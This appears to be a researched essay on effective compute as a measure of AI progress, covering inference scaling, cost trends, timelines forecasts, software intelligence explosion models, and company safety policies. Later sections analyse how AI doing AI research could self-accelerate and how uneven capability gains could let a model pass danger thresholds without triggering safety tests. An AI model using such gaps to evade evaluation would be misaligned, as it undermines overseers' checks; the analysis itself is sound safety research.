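A developer can also generate many answers and select one. If each answer independently has a 2% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of k answers is right is 1 − 0.98^k, which is 18% for 10 answers and 87% for 100. The developer still has to recognize the right answer, for example by running a program's tests. A majority vote would probably fail here, because the right answer would have to be more common than any wrong one.

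Search explores partial solutions and spends more effort on the promising ones. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional, when its network chose moves without searching. With search it reached 5,185, far above the world's best players, whose ratings are in the low 3,000s.

Finally, several agents can divide a large task or check each other's work. Compute rises with the number of agents and how long they run, but the task doesn't always finish sooner, since some steps have to wait for others.

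### A curve instead of a score

When a model can spend different amounts of compute on each answer, it has a curve of scores, one for each budget. Toby Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) plots this curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's scores rose in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the tokens by the same factor.

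The line can't stay straight, because scores can't exceed 100%. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, another of Ord's essays, shows that such curves are S-shaped over a wide enough range. Repeated sampling produces the same shape, so a straight stretch on the chart doesn't show whether a reasoning model uses its tokens better than repeated sampling would. Ord guessed that OpenAI's o1 did, but found little evidence for this in the company's published figures.

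Two models' curves can cross. In this invented example, model A starts higher and model B gains more from extra tokens.

| Tokens per answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 45% | 45% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 60% |

Suppose ten times the training compute adds 10 points at every token budget. Model B then has a tenth of A's effective compute at 1,000 tokens and ten times A's at 100,000. Each figure is correct only for its own budget, so the budget has to be reported with it. If the curves were parallel, the comparison would be the same at every budget. Ord thinks parallel curves may be the usual case, based on the leaderboard of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, though he had no data that isolated the effect of more reinforcement learning.

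A model's score can change with the compute it spends on each answer, so a published index has to choose which score to use. The Epoch Capabilities Index now takes each model's best result across its settings, according to Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method*. Under that rule, a model that needs 100,000 tokens per answer can tie with one that needs 1,000.

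### What is ten times more inference worth?

Two studies are the usual sources for an exchange rate between the two kinds of compute: Andy Jones's 2021 work on board games, and a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord takes from them that ten times more inference often improves results as much as 3 to 10 times more pretraining. He suggests a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude (OOMs):

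effective OOMs = OOMs of pretraining + 0.7 × OOMs of inference

The invented model from the start had an effective compute of 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. If it uses ten times as many tokens per answer, the rule adds 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 5, which raises its effective compute to 6 × 10²³ FLOP. With a hundred times as many tokens, the factor is 25 and the result is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If each tenfold increase instead adds between 0.5 and 1 orders of magnitude, Ord's full range, the hundredfold increase could be worth 10 to 100 times the training compute.

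Two ways of getting the same improvement can differ in total cost, because a developer pays for training once and for inference with every answer. Which is cheaper depends on how many answers the model will give. Ord's rough figures for a GPT-4-class model are a trillion parameters, 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. The table compares two ways to improve this model by the same amount: making each answer ten times as long, or using five times the training compute, split between parameters and text by the Chinchilla rule. The second option makes the model about 2.2 times as large, so each answer also costs about 2.2 times as much.

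| Answers over the model's life | Total compute with longer answers (FLOP) | Total compute with more training (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 10 billion | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 100 billion | 20.6 × 10²⁶ | 7.5 × 10²⁶ |

The two use the same amount of compute at about 15 billion answers. For one very hard question, longer reasoning takes little compute by comparison. Even a trillion tokens would take 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 3% of the original training run.

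Developers can also spend more compute on training so that the model needs less to run, as Meta did when it trained Llama 3 8B on extra text. The corrected Chinchilla formula from the discussion of data gives the same predicted loss for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens as for one with 35 billion parameters trained on about 3.7 trillion. The smaller model takes 30% more compute to train and half as much to run. An index that compares models at equal loss would record this as a fall in training efficiency, even though the change would benefit a company with many users.

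### The rate changes and then runs out

By the same formula, halving the model again, to 17.5 billion parameters, takes more than five times the original training compute. A model with 10 billion parameters can't reach the target loss no matter how much text it is trained on. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* says that trades between training and inference compute typically work over a few orders of magnitude, with diminishing returns outside that range.

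Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes a passage in which Villalobos and Atkinson expected each technique they studied to save about one order of magnitude of compute. But they declined to give a general figure because techniques and domains differed so much. As models grew, the useful range widened for some techniques and narrowed for others.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a newer paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares how many tokens models need to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. A model trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, 14 times as many as the 111,300 needed by a model trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP. (MIRI gives the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, which doesn't match its own token counts.) At the 14-fold rate, using ten times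 as many tokens is equivalent to using about seven times as much training compute.

But tokens from different models take different amounts of computation. If the better-trained model also has about three times as many parameters, each of its tokens takes three times the computation, and the other model needs only 4.5 times as much compute to match it. Ten times more inference would then be worth more than 30 times the training compute. An exchange rate that doesn't specify whether inference is measured in tokens or computation can be off by a factor of four or five for this reason alone.

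The task matters at least as much. Ord expects inference to help most where a computer can check the solution, where people would reason methodically, and where they would need a long time. Extra reasoning helps little on questions a person can answer at a glance. Users can therefore use 1,000 times the normal amount of compute on a deep mathematics problem and nothing extra on an easy question, whereas a larger pretraining run raises the cost of answering both.

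Many techniques also reach a plateau, beyond which ten times more inference compute is equivalent to no extra training compute. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times its normal inference budget might not benefit from most of it. Better methods let models benefit from more inference compute before they plateau. On ARC-AGI, OpenAI's o3 scored between 76% and 88% depending on its budget, with no visible plateau at its largest budget, which was 10,000 times that of o1-mini. The same multiple of inference compute can therefore be useless for one model and valuable for another released a year later.

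### How much of the gain from reasoning models is longer answers?

Ord tried to separate what reinforcement learning adds to a reasoning model from what longer answers add. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the model he assumed it came from, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at several token budgets and used it to estimate the model's score with as many tokens as the older model used. He attributed the difference between that estimate and the older model's score to training, and the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

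| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ho and Berg had put the share for these models at about half. They credited training with all of the new model's gain when its reasoning was switched off. But even in that mode it wrote about twice as much as the older model, so some of the gain they credited to training came from longer output. They also divided the gain in units of compute, while Ord divided it in percentage points.

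Ord's guess about the base model doesn't weaken his conclusion, because reinforcement learning would have contributed even less if Anthropic had started from something better than the October model. Bending his lines to allow for the 100% ceiling doesn't reverse the result either. The harder problem is that the two contributions depend on each other. As Ord says, reinforcement learning taught the model to make good use of chains up to 30 times as long. The older model might have gained little from the extra tokens without that training, which would have added only 4 to 9 points on its own. Most of the improvement needed both, so the percentages apply only at the older model's answer length and can't serve as two independent multipliers. The data also come from one company's models and three tests of mathematics and science.

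Ord (2025) concludes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that reinforcement learning improves models too little at a fixed answer length to drive AI progress, so more progress will have to come from inference, which users will have to pay for each time they use a model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the burden may be short-lived because the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly. It adds that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin, and that methods have probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3.

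Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues against counting every increase in spending as inference scaling. Suppose a model spends $0.10 on a task that costs $10 in human labour, and its successor spends $6 on a task that costs $600. Spending per task has grown 60-fold, but both models cost 1% as much as a person, and the second can do a much larger task. On this view, only gains that require a rising share of the human cost come from inference scaling. The distinction matters for METR's time horizons, because later models succeed at longer tasks and would use more tokens even if they were no less efficient. With a fixed set of questions like GPQA, the tasks stay the same size, so Ord's comparison avoids the problem.

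### Inference that goes into training

Developers also use inference to produce training data, and the resulting improvement stays in the model. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that the effects of the shift toward inference depend on which use gets most of the compute.

AlphaGo Zero shows how the second use works. Its network guided a search through possible moves, and the search played better than the network alone. DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices and the results of the games, then ran the search again with the improved network. After 40 days and 29 million games, the compute used for search during training had made the network strong enough to play at a professional level without any extra compute for search at each move.

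A language-model developer could try the same cycle by taking the answers a model reached through long reasoning and training it to give them without that reasoning. Ord considers this plausible but unproven, because the improvement may stop early or each round may need a larger model.

An analyst can easily leave this inference out of training compute, just as they can leave out the teacher's compute in distillation. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters generates solutions, and the developer keeps one in a hundred to build a training set of a trillion tokens. Training a model of the same size on that set takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating all the attempts takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 30 times as much. An analyst who counted only the compute used to train the new model would attribute the effect of the generation compute to unusually good data.

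### Does the cost of a given result keep falling?

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year across five benchmarks. In early 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop.

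The fall is uneven here too, at 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold in mathematics. It is fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. A reader of their article added that investors' money lets AI companies sell below cost, so falling prices would overstate the technical improvement.

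*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gets very different answers from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, depending on how price is measured. The price of using the same model fell by about 10% a year over 2025 and 2026. Adjusted for the quality of the models on sale, the price fell by about 52% a year. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than the price per token fell.

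Part of the difference between a halving and a 13-fold drop probably comes from what each study measures. Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest way to reach a score, while Zhu's index covers the wider market, including models that few careful buyers would choose. The price trend also depends on how quality is measured. When Zhu excluded benchmarks that may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed (a correlation of 0.998), but the yearly price trend moved by 0.49 log points, a factor of 1.6. As with correlated benchmarks, stable rankings are poor evidence about the size of the gaps between models, which estimates of effective compute rely on.

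### Best result, fixed budget, number of copies

A single index of progress can combine three quantities: the best result a model can produce with no limit on compute, the result it produces with a fixed amount of compute, and the number of copies that can run at once. The same improvement can raise some of these and lower others.

| Change | Best result at any cost | Result at a fixed cost | Copies for the same money |
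|---|---|---|---|
| Better training, same model size | Higher | Higher | Same |
| Option to reason 100 times as long | Higher on some tasks | Same | 1% as many if all use it |
| Smaller model with the same abilities | Same | Higher | More |
| Cheaper chips | Same | Higher | More |

Ord points to the second row. Dario Amodei has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it. If each copy needs 100 times the usual inference compute to reach a new level of ability, chips that could have run a million copies can run only 10,000. A model that reached the same level through pretraining could have a far larger immediate effect, even though an index based on best scores would rate the two equally.

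Hardware growth offsets some of the extra compute spent on each answer. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated in November 2026 that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in one year, while their raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Raw operations per second are a poor guide to how well a chip runs a model, so Epoch AI built an Inference Performance Index to compare chips (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 gives a 1.8-fold improvement in agent capacity per unit of raw computing power, which a count of FLOP would miss. None of this growth makes an individual agent more capable. If each task also took ten times as many tokens, the larger stock of chips would complete less than half as many tasks as before.

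The number of copies depends even more on which model the chips run. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) projected how many agents could run on the hardware that memory-chip supplies allow manufacturers to build from 2025 through 2027. That hardware could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once with the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. The 1.9 billion may well produce more on a large volume of routine work, but adding copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro wouldn't help with a problem that it can't solve however much compute it uses.

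## What do forecasts lose if progress is not one quantity?

Long-range forecasts use effective compute as a middle step. A forecaster projects its growth, then converts it into an outcome people care about, such as the year when AI can do most human work. How much an error in effective compute harms the forecast depends on that conversion.

### What four forecasts convert effective compute into

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model converts effective compute into a date. She estimated how much computation training an AI with human-level abilities would take, mostly from comparisons with the human brain, and projected when developers would have that much. Her median forecast was around 2050.

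Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the late date in Cotra's forecast mainly to her rate of algorithmic progress. She started from the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown had measured on image classifiers, a gain of 68% a year. She lowered it to about 30%, partly because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at human-level AI. Epoch AI's later data put the gain at 200% a year. With hardware included, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, compared with 10.7-fold in the later data.

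Her model required growth of roughly twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting only the algorithmic rate would shorten the 22 years to 13. Astral Codex Ten attributes the low estimate of algorithmic progress to measuring it against an easy target, AlexNet's accuracy.

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model converts effective compute into the share of human tasks that AI can do. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, his best guess is that human-level AI needs 10,000 times the effective compute of an AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. He interpolates between these two points. In the model, effective compute grows faster as AI takes over tasks in hardware and software research. Without that feedback, crossing the gap would take about seven years at Cotra's growth rate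 and four at the later rate. The interpolation assumes that a given amount of effective compute always lets AI do the same share of tasks, however the developer reached it. That is doubtful if reinforcement learning improves programming much more than other work.

In his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and converted the total into jumps in general ability. He expected another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by the end of 2027. He listed many gains from tools, reasoning and post-training separately as "unhobbling", so his total relies less on converting them into training compute.

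*AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the current model from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress. The model converts effective compute into coding automation and then into research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. The original version extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute is needed for an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. It then simulates how soon a company reaches that level as AI does more of the work.

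When AI Futures Project switched from its previous model to this one, its forecast date for full coding automation became three to five years later. The group attributes more of its change of view to better modelling than to new evidence. The model implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms, an assumption that could fail if developers run short of text.

### Why does an intelligence explosion depend on r?

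Several of these forecasts include a possible software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI does AI research while computing hardware stays roughly fixed. Whether a model predicts one often depends on a parameter called r. Davidson defines it as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research inputs double. Researchers commonly estimate it as

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

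Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling its efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Each doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much new work as the last, but the AI doing it is 2^r times as efficient, so the doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 2, each takes half as long as the one before, and if r is 0.5, each takes about 1.4 times as long.

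An r above 1 therefore means that progress accelerates, but not necessarily quickly. If the first doubling takes a year, the whole series of doublings would take two years when r is 2 and about 15 years when r is 1.1, though some limit will stop it before the end.

The calculation also assumes that the intervals can keep shrinking. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time if each generation of AI takes a fixed time to build, however quickly the improvements grow. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added a related delay to the AI Futures model (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Software improvements in the model now take effect only after a training run, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

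Estimates of r inherit the wide range of estimates of software progress. Tadepalli puts the growth of research staff at frontier companies at a continuous rate of 0.86 a year, or about 2.4-fold. With that figure in the denominator, r would be:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Continuous rate | r |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.69 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.10 | 1.3 |
| 10-fold | 2.30 | 2.7 |
| 20-fold | 3.00 | 3.5 |

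Some earlier estimates of r used a threefold gain. Epoch AI points out that the tenfold gain in Anson Ho's best guess would make an explosion look much more likely. In the table, going from a threefold to a tenfold gain doubles r.

### Did larger training runs inflate r?

If some methods work better at larger scales, part of the measured software progress came from growth in hardware, and that part would stop in an intelligence explosion in which hardware stayed fixed.

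*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example. Let A be the quality of algorithms and T the training compute, and suppose that

capability = min(A, T) × T

Once A is larger than T, capability equals T². An analyst who measures algorithms by dividing capability by compute, T, gets T, and so finds that algorithms improve exactly as fast as compute grows. If compute stopped growing, this measured progress would fall to zero, even if researchers kept improving A.

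The real effect is smaller, but it could still decide the outcome. Forethought estimates that holding compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP would have roughly halved the growth rate of efficiency between 2017 and 2025. That growth rate is the numerator of r, so r would halve too. With research staff growing at 0.86 a year, r would fall from 1.4 to 0.7. These values are only illustrative because the staff figure covers a shorter and more recent period, but r would halve whatever the staff growth rate.

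In the essay where it raised this objection, Epoch AI says that existing models of an explosion leave out training compute as a source of software progress. After weighing this against the faster tenfold rate, Ho thought an explosion less likely than before, though he still put the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year at about 15%.

But past progress may not reliably predict how research would go with fixed hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large scales because they were scaling up. If their hardware had been fixed, they might have found other methods suited to it.

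Forethought adds that more compute makes new kinds of methods useful and their advantages easier to notice. An explosion that began when training runs used 10³² FLOP could benefit from methods that don't help at 10²⁷. The rate of progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP would then be a poor guide to either case. Ho and colleagues similarly note in their benchmark study that if gains depend on scale, the improvement available at a given compute budget may be greater when the budget is larger.

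### How much does r fall if companies measure every year?

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) agrees that the objection lowers r but thinks the effect is probably small. In the article, dated 26 November, he imagines a company that trains a leading model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, then compares the two sets of methods. He invented all the figures.

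| | 2026 methods at 2026 scale | 2026 methods at 2025 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ |
| Compute the 2025 methods need to match the result (FLOP) | 10 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Gain | About 3 | 2.5 |

The 2.5 figure is the better guide to an explosion, because a company with fixed hardware couldn't increase its training compute in the meantime. The difference is modest because the comparison covers only one year. For example, both models are Transformers, so the Transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs doesn't affect the result.

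Even a modest correction can matter when r is close to 1. With staff growth of 0.86, the unrounded full-scale gain of 3.3 gives an r of 1.40, while the 2.5-fold gain gives 1.07, which removes most of the margin above the threshold. Davidson has also heard rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside companies. The same proportional correction to a tenfold gain lowers r only from 2.7 to 2.3, so the forecast is still an explosion.

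His invented figures may exaggerate the effect of scale. In them, the gain rises by about 83% with each tenfold increase in compute. In the larger experiments by Chen and colleagues, the best new design's gain over a standard Transformer rose by only about 9%. At that rate, tripling the compute would inflate a year's measured gain by 4%, rather than the 33% his figures give. But the 9% comes from a few changes to one kind of network, and nobody has published the equivalent figure for a frontier company's full set of yearly improvements.

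The reply also depends on how companies measure progress. Davidson guesses that they probably compare a new model with the scaling curve of recent methods every few months. If a company kept the 2025 methods as its reference for several years, the inflation would accumulate. At the slope his figures imply, three years of threefold growth in compute would make the 2026 methods look 2.4 times as good as they were at the 2025 scale. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with Davidson, notes that AI companies hold the data needed to settle such questions, which Davidson wants them to publish.

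Even if his guess is right, it doesn't fix the problem with estimates of r based on the public record. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, for instance, fitted one equation to models from 2012 to 2023, so it didn't compare each year's methods with the previous year's.

The company may also have discovered the 2026 methods through larger experiments, which it couldn't have run with fixed hardware. In that case, even the 2.5 is too high, because running those methods at the 2025 scale doesn't remove this benefit of growing compute. The 2.5 could also be too low, because researchers designed and tuned the 2026 methods for the larger run and might have found a better recipe for the smaller one. Experiments that hold a research team's compute fixed would test both possibilities. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that such experiments are the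 best way forward, because experts disagree so widely about whether the feedback loop would sustain itself.

### Capability and efficiency as separate conditions

Measuring r perfectly would not remove the assumption that doubling efficiency is equivalent to doubling research labour. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

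His October 2026 model replaces the single quantity with two. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute delivers on those tasks. He defines effective compute as inference compute multiplied by efficiency, because the compute in his model runs AI researchers instead of training them. Cotra and the other forecasters use the term for a measure of training.

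An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks faster, but people still have to do the rest, which holds up the whole project. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of tasks, but the same amount of AI labour has to cover all of them.

Tadepalli calculates a separate r for each condition. For efficiency, he divides its growth rate of 0.92 a year by the 0.86 for research staff, which gives 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons and attributes 46% of their growth to software. Judging by the lengths of METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. After allowing for how easily one research task can substitute for another, he gets 3.45. Both values are above 1, but lowering the efficiency figure by about 6% would prevent an explosion in the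 model.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the literature. The efficiency condition held in 56% of them and the capability condition in 85%, but both held in only 49%. He stresses that this is not a 49% probability of an explosion, since the simulations only reflect the spread of the published evidence.

In the model, whether an explosion occurs depends most on the rate of efficiency progress. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, whereas knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. Explosions occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

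The problem of scale remains even after the two conditions are separated. Tadepalli's 0.92 pools four estimates, including 1.17 from the falling price of running models and 0.09 from the scale-independent gains in the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Efficiency returns would be 1.4 using only the 1.17 and 0.1 using only the 0.09. The 0.09 is too low for research with fixed compute because it leaves out all of the Transformer's advantage, including the part that already appears in small models. The 1.17 could be too high because developers can use larger training budgets to improve small models, which makes a given level of ability cheaper to run.

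The model also omits researchers' need for compute to run experiments, which could slow an explosion. It assumes that people always keep some share of the tasks, so it can't describe fully automated research. And although it divides progress into two quantities, one of them still combines improvements that differ in important ways. If AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would count that only as an efficiency gain. AI Futures Project expects this kind of improvement in research taste to drive an explosion, if one happens.

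### What if a new paradigm changes the unit?

In an online discussion, Davidson described a case in which effective compute might barely rise despite enormous progress. In his example, a new approach to AI makes each doubling of compute improve ability as much as a 1,000-fold increase does today. This could bring more than ten years of progress at the pace of 2020 to 2025. Effective compute would grow by over ten orders of magnitude when measured against today's methods, but it might grow by only one or two when measured within the new paradigm.

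Because the slopes differ, a 1,000-fold increase in the old paradigm equals one doubling in the new one. Ten orders of magnitude is three and a third such increases, which gives three and a third doublings, or a factor of about 10. The same improvement in ability is therefore a factor of 10 billion in old units and about 10 in new ones.

The value of r would also be ten times as large in old units as in new ones for the same research and results. The usual threshold of 1 assumes that doubling efficiency doubles the research that AI can do. That can't be true in both units, so an r below 1 measured within the new paradigm wouldn't rule out an explosion.

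Yudkowsky raised a related objection to Cotra's model because he expected a paradigm change that wouldn't fit into a steady rate of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten judged in 2026 that nothing so disruptive had happened. Reasoning models had visibly bent the time-horizon trend in 2024, but the bend was probably too small to matter much over the twelve orders of magnitude in Cotra's forecast. A new paradigm remains a risk for long forecasts, but it doesn't explain why Cotra's went wrong.

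### Which conclusions survive without one index?

Forecasts of automation in the next year or two can largely do without effective compute. Lifland and colleagues describe a simple alternative based on how much AI speeds up programmers. In Daniel Kokotajlo's version, AI makes them 2 times as fast in August 2026, the increase over normal speed doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The increase must grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The full model gives similar dates whether it sets the requirement from programmers' speed, time horizons or company revenue.

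The team's newer forecasts are also independent of the index. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI able to replace all human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, because METR had estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up. The team's main model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. But they also extrapolated the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated, which gave late 2027, and staff reports of how much AI helped them, which gave mid-2028. Neither extrapolation requires a figure for effective compute. However, both rely on recent trends continuing, and employees may overestimate how much AI helps them.

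Some errors in the index have little effect on longer forecasts. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, a tenfold error in estimating how much of it human-level AI needs moves the date by only about a year. Errors in the growth rate matter more because they compound, as they did in Cotra's model. Her general expectation that more compute would keep producing more capable AI doesn't depend on combining hardware and algorithms into one number.

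A forecast in which hardware growth slows or stops is much less secure if it assumes algorithms will keep improving at the past rate, because that rate may have depended on hardware growth. A forecast of a software intelligence explosion is the extreme case. Plausible measurements of r fall on both sides of 1, and Tadepalli's second condition can fail even when r is high. Predictions about which jobs AI will automate at a given level of effective compute are also weak, because two models with the same effective compute can be good at different tasks.

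## How have company safety policies used effective compute?

AI companies have to decide during training whether a model needs new safety tests. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all adopted effective compute as a way to time these tests. In 2025, Anthropic also used it to define a dangerous pace of progress. Anthropic replaced both rules in 2026 and now judges the pace by how fast its models' overall capabilities improve.

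### A timer for safety tests

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Testing for such abilities takes time, and a model can keep improving while staff run the tests. The company therefore committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It would also test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools.

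Anthropic combined this testing schedule with a safety buffer. It wanted its tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Suppose the danger begins at 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the tests give a warning from 10²⁵. A model that passes its tests just below 10²⁵ is tested again just below 4 × 10²⁵. Training can continue while staff complete those tests, because effective compute can still grow by a factor of 1.5 before the model becomes dangerous.

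In the first version of its Preparedness Framework (December 2023), OpenAI planned tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. If effective compute grew 100-fold, OpenAI would need to run six rounds of tests under these rules, Anthropic three and Google DeepMind two. The comparison is rough because each company measured growth against its own methods, so the same improvement could count as a doubling at one company and a fourfold increase at another.

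In 2023 Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning. It gave loss on a test set as an example of how to track this, but that measure misses most of what fine-tuning adds. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines effective compute only for the pretrained model. A K-fold increase in effective compute means the model improves on relevant tasks as much as the baseline model would with K times the training compute. The company planned to measure this on a weighted mix of datasets in fields such as coding and science, and called the choice of method an open research question. It still used elapsed time to account for post-training improvements because it had no metric for them.

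Anthropic also used effective compute to help decide when to pause or limit training. If a model needed stronger security than the company had in place, it would not train another with equal or greater effective compute until that security was ready. If a model fell just short of a danger threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase in effective compute.

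### A large gain below the trigger

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, exposed a weakness in using effective compute to decide when safety tests are due. In an internal test that involved fixing bugs or adding features in open-source software, it solved 64% of the problems, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus, the company's previous best model. Yet Anthropic estimated that effective compute had increased less than fourfold, so its policy did not require a full round of safety tests, though the company tested the model anyway.

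Anthropic didn't publish the measurement behind this figure, so outsiders can't tell why the two results diverged. Post-training may have brought much of the coding gain, in which case a measure based on loss would have missed it. Coding may also have improved more than other skills. Even matching models on the coding test might not have shown whether the model had crossed the fourfold line, because the answer would depend on the conversion rate. If that test had a slope of 0.2 in the ECI formula, as in the invented CORE-Bench example, the improvement would be about 5 points, which is worth 2.2 times the training compute at the Llama 2 rate and 4.6 times at the Llama 3.1 rate.

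The buffer could also fail if gains are uneven. Suppose a model's effective compute rises 3-fold on average but 10-fold on a dangerous skill. The model could go from just below the warning level to well past the danger level without reaching the fourfold increase that triggers testing. It would then be tested only because of the three-month limit.

The buffer was also hard to use in practice. In a review of the policy's first year, still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that staff hadn't designed the tests in one field to establish a sixfold buffer. The company couldn't predict a buffer with confidence using its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough estimates. It dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 but kept the fourfold trigger. It also extended the three-month limit to six months, because frequent testing had left teams too little time to improve their methods.

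### Two years of progress in one

In version 2.1, Anthropic also set two danger thresholds for AI that does AI research. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It would cross the higher one if it could cause a "dramatic acceleration", which Anthropic defined as two years' worth of average growth in effective compute within one year. The company would then need at least enough security to stop state-level attackers from stealing the model.

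To estimate average growth, Anthropic multiplied three yearly rates for the period from early 2018 to early 2024:

4.2 (training compute) × 2.8 (algorithms) × 3 (post-training) ≈ 35

Growth of 35-fold a year comes to about 1,200-fold over two years (35²), which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. The first two factors in the yearly rate come from Epoch AI's research, with the 2.8 taken from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study. The third is Anthropic's informal estimate.

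Squaring the yearly rate magnifies any error in it. The table shows how the threshold changes if one factor is different.

| Assumption | Growth in one year | Two years of growth in one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's figures | 35-fold | 1,200-fold |
| Algorithms at 1.8, the low end of Ho and colleagues' interval | 23-fold | 510-fold |
| Algorithms at 6.3, the high end | 79-fold | 6,300-fold |
| No gain from post-training | 12-fold | 140-fold |
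| Post-training at 10, about the one-off gain from early reasoning models | 118-fold | 14,000-fold |

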